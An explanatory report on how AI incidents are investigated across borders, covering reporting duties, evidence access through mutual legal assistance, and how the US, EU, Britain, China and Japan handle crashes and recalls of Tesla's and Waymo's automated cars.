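# Investigating AI incidents across borders: evidence, manufacturers' cooperation and information sharing

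## What has to happen after an AI incident, and why do borders get in the way?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system contributes to actual harm. For example, a car under driver assistance hits a pedestrian, or a patient takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice. Investigators have to find out what happened and why, and if their work is to protect anyone beyond the first victim, they also have to tell everyone else who uses the same system. This last step is hard under the usual arrangements because one company may supply the same software to users in dozens of countries at once, while each country investigates under its own law and with whatever evidence it can get.

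### Incidents, hazards and near misses

In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) drew up definitions for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, after a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. The definitions are based on the distinction between actual and potential harm. Under these definitions, an AI incident leads directly or indirectly to at least one of four kinds of harm: harm to people's health (including mental health), to the operation of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

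A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. Luck often decides whether an event is an incident or a near miss, because the same defect produces an incident when nobody catches the error and a near miss when somebody does. An investigator can learn as much from a near miss as from an incident, but the law usually deals much more with incidents.

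Perset and Aranda also left each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to cover, and how severe an incident must be to count as serious. So many governments probably would not have agreed otherwise. As a result, the same event can oblige a company to act in one country and have no legal standing in another.

### Three inquiries into one event

Several inquiries with different purposes can follow the same injury. A safety investigation looks for causes to prevent a repeat, and does not assign blame or punish anyone. The standard model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB establishes the facts of an accident, determines one or more probable causes and issues recommendations to prevent similar accidents. Its proceedings have no adverse parties and do not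 determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*.

In an enforcement investigation, a regulator or prosecutor asks whether someone broke a law, and the result may be a fine, a ban or a prison sentence. In a civil lawsuit, the injured person seeks compensation and has to prove only what the claim requires. Most such suits settle, often on confidential terms, and the public may then never learn what caused the incident.

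These inquiries run at the same time and compete for the same evidence. Under the US statute on highway accidents, which OpenJurist reproduces, when the NTSB takes up a crash that a state is also investigating, the two must coordinate so that both get timely access to the information they need, including for the state's criminal and enforcement work. Facts found in one inquiry can also be used in another. AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation* notes that courts may admit the facts that the NTSB uncovers, and that later litigation has sometimes brought out further facts and ended in a different finding of fault. AOPA is an association of aircraft owners and pilots, so it has reason to dwell on cases where the NTSB blamed the pilot too soon, but a safety finding still need not be final. Because courts may admit an investigator's facts and reach their own finding of fault, a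 company's lawyers are wary of a safety investigator who promises not to blame anyone.

Aviation has had accident investigation bodies like the NTSB for decades, but a company whose chatbot has hurt someone is more likely to hear from a regulator, a prosecutor or the victim's lawyer than from an accident investigator.

### Four steps in four countries

Four things have to happen before the lessons from an incident in one place can protect people in another, whoever investigates. Someone has to notice the harm and report it, investigators have to secure the evidence, they have to establish the cause, and then the finding has to reach everyone who uses the same product.

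Suppose a company in country A makes a chatbot that pharmacies use to answer questions about medicines. The chatbot runs on servers in country B. On Monday the company releases an update. On Wednesday a patient in country C follows the chatbot's advice, takes ten times the proper dose and ends up in hospital. Pharmacies in country D use the same version.

**Noticing and reporting.** The doctor in C sees an overdose and has no particular reason to suspect software. The company has a record of the conversation but does not know about the overdose. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found this gap in more severe cases, such as a model helping a user work towards a biological weapon. The developer sees the dangerous event, but the harm occurs outside its systems, and no single party sees both. Yet the two laws the paper examined, the EU AI Act and California's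 SB 53, mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. In the pharmacy case, there may be no duty to report, or the company may have to report only to the authorities in A, by a deadline that varies by law.

Suppose a pharmacist in D spots the same mistake and throws the printout away. That is a near miss, and in many places nobody has to report it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defends roughly this arrangement, arguing that voluntary channels suit near misses better because broad mandatory triggers would produce so many trivial reports that serious ones would be missed. The concern is fair, but it is also what one would expect from an industry body whose members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, would have to file the reports. The Forum also concedes that voluntary sharing declines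 quickly once participants fear penalties or lawsuits, and a pharmacy chain that has just given out bad advice has good reason to fear both.

Borders also make it harder to see that incidents are related. If ten countries each have one patient with an odd overdose, none of them has enough cases to see a pattern. Gomez and colleagues point out that existing frameworks assess AI incidents one at a time, whereas EU rules for banks and other financial firms make them add together related computer failures that share a root cause. Somebody would have to do the same for AI incidents across countries, because a national regulator sees only its own country's cases.

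**Securing evidence.** Investigators in C have the patient's phone and perhaps a screenshot. The full record of the conversation is in B, and the history of the update and records of any tests the company ran before release are in A. A regulator in C can send the company a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers, but it has little power to enforce that demand outside C. If the company has no office, staff or assets in C, it can decline to reply with little consequence.

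Investigators can do somewhat more when a company has an office in their country. Petrequin (2026) reported in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* that French investigators looking into X, the social media platform, and Grok, the chatbot available on it, searched X's French premises in February 2026. Prosecutors also summoned Musk himself to a "voluntary" interview in April, but could say only that his absence would not stop the investigation. Authorities can also use their control over sales. This gives them more leverage where they approve a product before sale, as under type approval for cars in the EU, than where the maker certifies its own product, as in the US.

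**Establishing the cause.** The fault might lie in the update, in the pharmacy chain's instructions to the chatbot, or in how the patient phrased the question. It might also be a rare bad answer from a system whose output varies between runs. To tell these apart, investigators would want to run the same version many times with the same settings and the same question, which usually only the developer can do. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident response as primarily the work of the developer's own technical, legal and security teams, which makes sense because they know the system. But the authorities in C then have to judge an explanation from the party with the most to lose, and they have no independent way to check it.

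**Passing the finding on.** Suppose C still establishes that the update made the chatbot drop decimal points, so that 2.5 milligrams became 25. The pharmacies in D need to know this at once. But the company may have supplied its records as confidential business information, which the regulator must not publish. The records may have come from another state on condition that C use them for one case only. Or the patient may have sued and then settled, and the settlement forbids both sides from talking about the case.

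The OECD has tried to make this last step easier. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, reduced 88 possible items of information about an incident to 29, seven of them mandatory, so that officials in one country could read and compare reports from another. A common form would help D understand a report from C, but it would not oblige C to send one. The framework is designed to complement national rules, and sharing under it remains subject to privacy, intellectual property and security laws, which tend to keep findings from leaving the country. It also gives no guidance on what to do after an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the steps after a report as a separate design choice, alongside who reports to whom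 and whether near misses count.

### Why software makes this harder

By comparison, a faulty brake part is still in the wreck after a car crash, and thousands of identical parts are in other cars, so engineers in D can buy one and test it without asking the manufacturer for anything. A recall takes months, but the evidence remains available while the parties argue.

A software update can change every unit at once. The fault in the pharmacy chatbot reached C and D on the same Monday, which leaves D very little time to learn from what happened in C. A repair can spread just as fast, which is an advantage over brake parts. If the company notices the error and corrects it on Thursday, patients everywhere are safer by Friday. By then, though, the faulty version may no longer be running anywhere, and the authorities in C may not yet have opened a file. The company has protected its users but has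 also, perhaps without thinking about it, removed the version investigators would need to examine. They can test it only if the company kept a copy, along with the settings and instructions in use at the time.

The logs raise the same difficulty. They sit with the developer or its hosting company, and the developer generally decides how long to keep them, subject to privacy laws that may require it to delete them. In an assessment of how states help one another with cybercrime, the Council of Europe said help has to come fast because of the "transnational and volatile nature" of electronic evidence. For example, one matter in the French investigation concerns a reply Grok posted in French that repeated a claim long associated with Holocaust denial. Grok later posted that the reply was wrong and had already been deleted. The words survive because so many people had shared them, but a screenshot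 does not preserve the model version or the instructions that produced them.

### Mutual legal assistance

When the evidence is abroad and the company will not hand it over, the traditional remedy is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to obtain evidence on its behalf. *Request for Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2022), the UK Home Office's guidance for foreign authorities, describes the procedure. A court or prosecutor in the requesting country writes a formal letter of request, which goes to the other state's central authority, the office set up to handle such requests. If the central authority agrees, it has the competent domestic body carry out the request. States use the procedure mainly for evidence that they can obtain only by compulsion, such as through a search or a court order to hand over records. Police forces can exchange much else directly,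 and the Home Office recommends that they do so first, partly because a central authority may send back a letter that lacks the necessary information.

In the pharmacy case, C would need to send one letter to B for the conversation and another to A for the update history. The central authority in each country would then apply its own law. Many states will use compulsion only if the conduct is also a crime in their own country, a condition called dual criminality. Careless software testing may well not be a crime in A.

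The European Commission's *E-evidence* puts the average time for this process at ten months. According to the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, the Council of Europe's assessment, from 2013 and 2014, found response times of six to 24 months and judged the procedures too complex, lengthy and resource-intensive. These figures describe criminal cases in general. A request for an AI model's test records could easily take longer, because few prosecutors have had to describe such records precisely enough for a foreign court to order them. Yet a faulty version of a model may last only from Monday to Thursday.

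Part of the delay comes from understaffing. An older account in the World Intermediary Liability Map, a Stanford project on the law of online platforms, describes central authorities, including the US Department of Justice's office, that faced more and more requests for communications data with little or no extra money. Part of the delay also comes from individual officials. The Council of Europe's *Mutual Legal Assistance Manual* calls the procedures "often bewildering" and warns that the result very often depends on the attitude of those who receive the request.

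They can also refuse. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Justice Department had told French authorities it would not help with their investigation of X. In Petrequin's account of that report, the department accused France in a letter of misusing its criminal justice system to interfere with an American business. The Paris prosecutor's office replied that it had no knowledge of any such letter, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026). The evidence for the refusal is therefore one newspaper's reporting. If the report is right, extra staff would not have helped, because the department objected to the investigation itself.

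Evidence that does arrive comes with conditions. Under the Home Office guidance, a state that has obtained material from the UK must ask the British central authority in writing before using it for another purpose or sharing it with a third country, and must explain what it will share and why. C would therefore have to ask before forwarding its file to D. The procedure is also meant for investigating and prosecuting crimes, so a safety investigator who suspects no offence and only wants to know why the chatbot dropped a decimal point has no obvious way to use it.

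Within the EU there has been a faster route since 18 August 2026. A judicial authority in one member state can order a service provider in another to produce electronic evidence within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency, and can order it to preserve data in the meantime. The preservation order is perhaps more useful for AI, because a version of a system can disappear quickly. The rules apply to specified providers that offer services in the Union, wherever they have their headquarters (McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*) and wherever they store the data (ComplexDiscovery's *Seven Days Out*). They too apply only to criminal cases. Denmark does not take part, and on the day the rules took effect Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported significant gaps in how the Netherlands and many other member states had implemented them. It is also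 uncertain how much of an AI developer's own material the rules cover, since the European Commission's examples are emails, messages in apps and details that identify a suspect, which are very different from a model's test records. The Commission has been seeking an agreement on electronic evidence with the United States, home to many of the largest AI developers, since 2019, and still lists the talks as ongoing.

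## Who investigates when the same automated car crashes in different countries?

Governments are better equipped to investigate cars than any other AI product, because most of the institutions are older than the software. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and a woman died. The county sheriff's office arrested the driver, who faced a manslaughter charge (Global News, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*, 2026). The federal car-safety regulator also opened a special investigation (dpa-AFX, *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Fatal Tesla Crash In Texas*, 2026). If the same car had hit a house in Bavaria, the police would also have come, but the authority responsible for the car's approval would have been Dutch, and Germany has no equivalent of its air accident investigators for road crashes.

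### The United States

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and can sell them without prior approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On 3 September 2026, for example, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, robotaxis that lack a conventional steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know what technical data Tesla relied on, and how far the certification depended on a judgement that some of the standards do not apply to such a car. Under type approval, an authority would have had to settle that question before the cars carried passengers.

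After vehicles are sold, NHTSA's main tool is the defect investigation, and a petition with little evidence can prompt the agency to open a review. In September 2026 someone petitioned it about Tesla robotaxis allegedly speeding in school zones, with three links to video footage as evidence. The agency opened a review about two weeks later (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). A serious case moves from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving reached that stage in March 2026 (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026).

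In a recall, the maker must notify owners and fix the defect free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall, but makers nearly always file first. Sometimes there is no recall. NHTSA closed its probe of the remote-driving feature after Tesla addressed the problems through a series of software updates, because the agency considered the incidents too rare and minor to justify further action.

To help it find defects, the agency has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes under a Standing General Order since 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers both driver assistance and automated driving systems. A company has five calendar days to report a serious crash if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before impact. A crash is serious if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened,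 or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle was towed away, and companies report many lesser crashes monthly. The five days start when the company receives any notice of the crash, even an unverified press report. A company that fails to report can be fined $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

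NHTSA's order applies only to crashes on public roads in the United States and its territories. If a Tesla hits a cyclist in Lyon, the order does not require Tesla to report the crash to NHTSA, even if the car was running the same software as one in Ohio. The order does not cover near misses either. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA responded to suggestions for wider reporting by keeping the order as it is, partly because reports of near misses would add to the burden on industry. The agency also plans to write the order into a regulation.

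NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. A company may claim confidentiality for only three items: the name of the software version, whether the car was within the conditions its system can handle, and the written account of the crash. But an investigator in another country would probably want those three most.

The NTSB may open its own safety investigation of the same crash. According to Automotive World's *Co-operation between parties and state essential for safer autonomous driving*, it selects crashes whose findings can advance general knowledge of road safety. For example, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the NTSB sent a team the next day. The NTSB can subpoena records, but it cannot order a recall, and carmakers are free to ignore its recommendations.

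### The European Union

Under the European Union's type-approval system, a carmaker must have a new type of vehicle approved before selling it. The approval authority of one member state checks the vehicle against EU and United Nations rules, and its approval is then valid across the Union. Tesla's authority is the RDW in the Netherlands, which has also approved the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

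Once the cars are on the road, two kinds of authority share the work, and each member state must keep them strictly separate. Under the type-approval regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024), an approval authority must review its approval of a type when it learns that the type may present a serious risk or break the rules. If the problem is serious enough, it must correct or withdraw the approval.

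The market surveillance authority checks vehicles already on its national market, whichever authority approved them. It can enter companies' premises on its own territory and demand whatever documents and access to software and algorithms it considers necessary. These powers are strong, but the authority has to run only one test a year for every 40,000 newly registered vehicles, with a minimum of five. A country with two million new registrations a year must therefore run at least 50 tests, including at least ten on emissions, which does not leave many for driver-assistance software.

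A member state may not keep an approved vehicle off its market just because it would not have approved the vehicle itself. But if its market surveillance authority finds a serious risk, Article 52 of the regulation (*National procedures for dealing with vehicles, systems, components and separate technical units*) requires the authority to make the company remove the risk without delay. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, the European Commission can also run tests and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle.

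None of these bodies routinely attends crashes. The police do, mostly to find out whether a driver broke the law. EU law requires member states to have independent investigators for accidents in the air, on the railways and at sea, but not on the roads. A few countries, including the Netherlands, have a safety board that can also investigate road crashes. In December 2021 Traffic Technology Today reported that most EU authorities did not routinely read the data stored in a crashed car. It also reported that the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, had called for an EU agency to oversee such investigations and for makers to report every collision that happened while an automated or assisted driving system was switched on. ETSC was still calling for the agency in *Tesla's US safety recall highlights concerns over Level 2 assistance systems* (2023), and still had no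 figure for how many crashes in the EU involved driver assistance.

### Britain, China and Japan

Britain has designed something closer to an NTSB for self-driving cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must appoint inspectors to understand and reduce risk, and they may not determine blame or liability. Inspectors can require anyone to hand over information and can search premises, normally with a warrant, but they cannot order anyone to fix anything. Obstructing them is punishable by up to two years in prison. They can require the police to let them interview a witness first, even one the police suspect of an offence. Unusually, they can also investigate near misses, because an incident needs only the potential to cause damage. They may also assist investigators outside the United Kingdom.

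The inspectors' powers do not yet appear to be in force. The official copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the section on their purpose as "prospective", meaning it has not started. The parts that started on 15 May 2026 mostly concern permits for automated passenger services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The Act also limits the inspectors to vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, so the police would still handle a crash under driver assistance after the powers take effect.

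In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a study for the UK transport department, Arnold and Perren expected the police, a regulator and an independent body to investigate the same crash in parallel. They recommended that the independent body investigate every collision involving a car that can drive itself, at least at first. The Act lets inspectors investigate but doesn't require them to. Arnold and Perren also thought the manufacturer would probably do the work of finding the cause in the regulator's inquiry. Britain kept the EU's rule on defects in its own version of Article 52, *Procedures for dealing with vehicles, systems, components and separate technical units*, so its market surveillance authority can require a manufacturer to remove a serious risk.

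In China, the traffic police handle the crash, the State Administration for Market Regulation handles defects and recalls, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology controls which vehicles may enter production. In August 2025, the market regulator and the ministry drew up a joint text on driver assistance, 市场监管总局's *关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (2025). It provides for special investigations of cars that do too little to monitor the driver and bars makers from switching that monitoring off. The market regulator usually presses the company to recall, and can order a recall if the company refuses.

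Japan similarly divides the work between the police and the transport ministry (MLIT), which can recommend a recall and then order one. The ministry publishes detailed recall information. Its *Vehicle Safety / Pollution Recall Campaign in Japan* (2024), about Tesla steering that could behave irregularly in the cold, lists 90 cars by type, including a single Model Y.

| Authority | What it investigates | Can it compel data? | Can it order a fix? | Does it publish? |
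|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: NHTSA | Defects and breaches of safety standards | Yes, with daily fines | Yes | Findings, recall filings and most crash-report data |
| US: NTSB | Crashes it selects | Yes, by subpoena | No, it recommends | Reports with probable cause |
| EU: approval authority | Vehicle types it approved | Yes, from the maker | Yes, it can correct or withdraw the approval | Limited by commercial secrecy |
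| EU: market surveillance authority | Any vehicle type on its market | Yes, including software | Yes | Warnings about hazards |
| Britain: statutory inspectors (apparently not yet in force) | Incidents with authorised self-driving vehicles | Yes, with criminal penalties | No | Government to decide by regulation |
| China: market regulator | Defects | Yes | Yes | Recall notices |
| Japan: transport ministry | Defects | Yes | Yes, after a recommendation | Recall notices |

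The table leaves out the police because they attend serious crashes in all of these countries. They can seize the car but have no general power to make a manufacturer change its software.

### The Autopilot recalls

The clearest comparison between these systems comes from Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance package. It uses a feature called Autosteer to keep the car in its lane, and it also keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, while the driver is supposed to stay alert. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on.

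NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency analysed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because the data were too thin, Autopilot was off, the other vehicle was at fault or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer, and in 145 it left a road with poor grip. Foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to check that they were paying attention.

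Tesla's filing of 12 December 2023, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), calls the recall voluntary and says Tesla chose it to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". NHTSA's record, which Justia reproduces in *Tesla Model S 2013* (2023), names the agency's defects office as the initiator. NHTSA's description is more informative, because the agency had met Tesla several times over the previous seven weeks and had discussed its expectation that Tesla would recall the cars voluntarily.

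The recall covered 2,031,220 cars built between October 2012 and 7 December 2023. The stated defect was that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla's remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turns Autosteer on, and suspended Autosteer use for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention.

On 5 January 2024, 24 days after the American filing, the Chinese market regulator announced a recall of 1,610,105 cars, according to its notice as relayed in Ni Hao's *超160万辆!特斯拉在中国大举召回* in the newspaper Global Times. Bloomberg's *Tesla Recalls 1.6 Million Cars in China Due to Autopilot Crash Risk* (2024) describes this as virtually every car Tesla had ever sold in China. (The state broadcaster CGTN (2024) combined it with a separate door-latch recall of 7,538 cars.) The stated defect was nearly the same as in the US: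 with assisted steering on, drivers may misuse the function and raise the risk of a collision. The remedy was also nearly the same, an update with additional controls and prompts, according to Moomoo's *Tesla Recalls Over 1.6 Million Cars in China Over Software Issues*. The Chinese build dates run to 20 December 2023, which suggests that some cars for China were still leaving the factory with the old software for about two weeks after Tesla had corrected its American production.

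It is less clear who initiated the Chinese recall. Ni writes that Tesla announced it, and mentions only the American investigation. Bloomberg noted that the recall closely mirrored Tesla's response to NHTSA. Most likely, Tesla chose to apply the same remedy in China, which gave China the benefit of a 28-month American investigation in 24 days. Canada benefited too, since Tesla said it would recall 193,000 cars there over similar concerns, according to DW's *A bad day for Tesla* (2023).

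NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), to examine whether the remedy had worked. It had counted 20 crashes of the same kinds in cars that already had the update, and its own early tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the American cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure counts only installations. If Chinese cars received the same update, the same doubts apply to them.

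### Why Europe did not follow

European owners got no recall. Within days of the American filing, the RDW said it had no plans for one, Reuters reported in *Dutch vehicle authority RDW says no Tesla recall planned in Europe*. The RDW pointed out that Tesla's steering functions in Europe must pass UN tests, and that European cars also monitor drivers and respond to misuse differently from American ones. It said it was in touch with Tesla.

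This argument is reasonable, since the American defect might not exist in Europe if the version sold there already had stricter limits. Two earlier findings still give reason for doubt. In 2020 Euro NCAP, a consumer testing body, looked at Tesla's system in Europe and warned of "possible overreliance", noting that the car judged the driver's attention only from the steering wheel. ETSC pointed to this warning after the American recall. In 2022 the German vehicle authority, the KBA, found "abnormalities" in Teslas during market surveillance tests, in an investigation focused on Autopilot. According to Electrek's *Tesla is forced to change Autopilot in Germany over regulatory pressure* (2022), Tesla had fixed some of them, but the KBA's president was still waiting for information from the company and said that without it the authority could not rule out that the systems broke the rules.

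NHTSA based its case on hundreds of crashes, many of which it knew about because companies had to report them. Europe had no comparable count, so the RDW could compare the American and European versions on paper and on a test track, but it could not show that European drivers were crashing less often. The lack of a European recall is therefore weak evidence that the European version was safe.

### A driverless taxi in three countries

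When a car with driver assistance crashes, investigators can always attribute the crash to the driver. They cannot do that with driverless taxis, whose operators have begun to expand abroad. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in several American cities. It brought cars to Tokyo in 2025 and announced that October that it would open a service in London.

If a Waymo car seriously injured someone in Phoenix, the local police would attend, Waymo would have five days to report the crash to NHTSA, and the NTSB could decide to investigate. In November 2026, CBT News reported that NHTSA was already examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations, most of which had happened after Waymo completed a software fix.

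The Metropolitan Police would investigate a crash in London. The statutory inspectors would be the obvious choice to find the cause, but only once their powers are in force and only if the government had authorised the car as self-driving. Until then, the police would have to explain the decisions of a system that no police force has much experience with. Police would also investigate a crash in Tokyo, and the transport ministry would consider whether the vehicle was defective. Waymo would not have to report either crash to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, although NHTSA is the regulator that knows Waymo's software best.

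### Should each country investigate for itself?

Countries have good reason to reach their own conclusions, because roads differ and the software performs differently on them. Electrek notes that Tesla improves Autopilot with data from its fleet, much of it from North America and especially California, so the system works better in some places than in others. A Norwegian regulator cannot learn much about how the system performs on ice from a good record in Arizona.

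When several authorities check the same manufacturer, one can also catch what another misses. In August 2026 Tesla began recalling 3 million cars in China because their door handles can stop working in some crashes and trap people inside. At least eight other carmakers were part of the same action. American regulators had announced only a month earlier that they would start work on a rule, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla recalls 3 million EVs in China over door handle safety* (2026). The US had moved first on Autopilot, and the KBA found problems in cars that had been approved in the Netherlands. A single world regulator would have been simpler for Tesla, but its delays would have held up every country.

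The main argument against this variety is that one country may have too few cases to show a pattern, as with the scattered overdoses. NHTSA needed 956 crashes to get 467 useful ones. A country with a twentieth as many Teslas and the same crash rate would have had about 23 useful crashes, split across three patterns, and might well have blamed careless drivers for all of them. Small countries also have fewer engineers and less leverage over manufacturers. Variety also makes explanations harder to check. When a company or an authority replies that its local version is different, as the RDW did, outsiders need comparable crash data to find out whether the difference matters.

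These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Having several authorities judge separately whether a car is safe enough for their roads is useful, but having them collect crash data separately, or not at all, is much less so. The EU could require manufacturers to report crashes to one agency, as ETSC has proposed, and member states could still interpret the reports differently. The time reporting takes is not a strong objection, since NHTSA estimates that all the companies reporting under its order together spend 19,208 hours a year on it, about the working time of ten people.

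## How do investigators get the data from the car and its maker?

A car that crashes with its automation on can leave up to four electronic records. The event data recorder stores a few seconds of basic data, such as speed and braking. In a car that can drive itself, another recorder stores when the automation was on. The car's computer keeps the maker's own logs, which are much more detailed. The car also sends part of this data, sometimes with video, to the maker's servers. Any trained investigator with the right tool can read an event data recorder, but only the maker can open its servers, which may be on another continent.

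### Event data recorders

An event data recorder continuously overwrites its data until a trigger, such as an opening air bag, makes it save the last few seconds. After a serious crash it locks that record, but the data can still be lost if the device is damaged. *Are We Prepared for Accidents in the Autonomous Electric Vehicle Era?*, an opinion column in Asia Business Daily, describes a Korean Tesla crash in which fire damaged the recorder so badly that the National Forensic Service could not analyse it. People then called on Tesla to disclose its telematics, the data that cars send to the company.

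EUDARTS Group's *EDR in Europe* describes how the EU introduced its requirements in two stages. Recorders with 41 items of data became compulsory for new types of car in July 2022 and for all newly registered cars in July 2024. Another 23 items became compulsory for all newly registered cars only in July 2026. These matter most for automation, because they include the status of adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, and whether the car was steering itself. From a 2023 car, an investigator may learn its speed and whether it braked, but not whether the software was steering.

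Investigators can read the recorder without the maker's permission. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 26.1.2022 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2022) requires the data to be available through the car's standard diagnostic port, or through a direct connection to the recorder if the crash has destroyed the port. The data must not be retrievable wirelessly. The maker must tell the approval authority how to read and interpret the data and, if the authority asks, must also tell makers of diagnostic tools.

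These access rules apply only in the EU. UN Regulation 160, the international standard for recorders, covers what data they collect and whether they survive a crash, but leaves the tools for reading them to national or regional rules, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Two countries can therefore require the same recorder but differ on whether their police can read its data.

In the United States, carmakers may choose whether to fit a recorder. If they do, federal rules govern what it stores, and the maker must make sure a tool for reading it is on sale. In 2024, NHTSA decided to lengthen the recording before a crash from five seconds to 20. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, so an investigator generally needs consent or a court's authorisation. There are a few exceptions, including federal safety investigations.

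### Recording who was driving

The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) keeps only a dated list of changes in control. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision, requires it to record when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. A note to the regulation suggests that a country might ask for room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. The list shows whether the person or the software was in control at a given moment, but investigators still need the event data recorder to see what the car did.

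However, the requirement covers automated driving systems, not driver assistance. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does not need a DSSAD, because the human is legally the driver throughout. Most of the crashes that regulators have investigated so far therefore involved cars that were not required to keep the one record designed to show whether the human or the system was in control.

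### The maker's logs and servers

Carmakers keep more detailed data, mostly to repair cars and improve the software. They usually decide what to log, in what format, and when to delete it. China is a partial exception, because electric cars there must send operating data to official monitoring platforms while they are on the road.

| Record | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
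| Event data recorder | Optional, with rules on its contents | Compulsory in all new cars since July 2024 | Compulsory in new models since 2022 |
| Recorder of when automation was on | No federal requirement; California requires autonomous vehicles to save 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision | Compulsory for automated driving systems | National standard in force since January 2026 |
| Maker's detailed logs in the car | Maker decides | Maker decides | Mostly the maker decides |
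| Data on the maker's servers | Maker decides | Maker decides, within privacy law | Electric cars must report operating data |

### How Dutch investigators learned to read Tesla's logs

After a Tesla Model S crashed in the Netherlands in 2016, with no other vehicle involved, Tesla said that Autopilot had been off. According to Jalopnik's *You Can Now Directly Read Data Logs From Tesla Vehicles*, Dutch officials had to rely on the company's word because Tesla had not yet released a tool for reading its crash data. Tesla later released one, but it did not cover the detailed logs, which were in Tesla's own format and had to be sent to the company for translation.

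Courts and prosecutors could also demand data from Tesla. The company complied, but handed over only what the order listed (NL Times, *Data collected by Tesla cars a goldmine for accident investigators*, 2021). The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), the government's forensic laboratory, said this data was a subset of signals, "only the ones requested, for a specific timeframe" (Reuters, carried by Claims Journal, 2021). The logs in the car contained every signal it had recorded.

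Tesla answered the question that the Dutch authorities had asked, so it would be unfair to call this obstruction. But the authorities did not know what else to ask for. "You cannot claim what you do not know," said Francis Hoogendijk, a digital investigator at the NFI.

Hoogendijk and colleagues therefore decoded the logs without Tesla's help. They took data from the Models S, X, Y and 3 and studied the software to learn what each entry meant. To check the results, they tested a Model S in 2019 and 2020 and found the logged speeds accurate to within about one kilometre per hour, according to ETSC's *Dutch data extraction breakthrough could lead to better road crash investigations* (2021). The logs also recorded the position of the accelerator, the angle of the steering wheel, and the use of the brakes and Autopilot.

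The logs went back much further than the data from an event data recorder, which saves only seconds. A car could hold more than a year of data, depending on how much someone drove. In Damen (2023), in *Congressen van de Europese vereniging van verkeersongevallen-onderzoekers*, a Dutch traffic prosecutor summarises a case in which the car kept its data for about a year and a half before overwriting the oldest.

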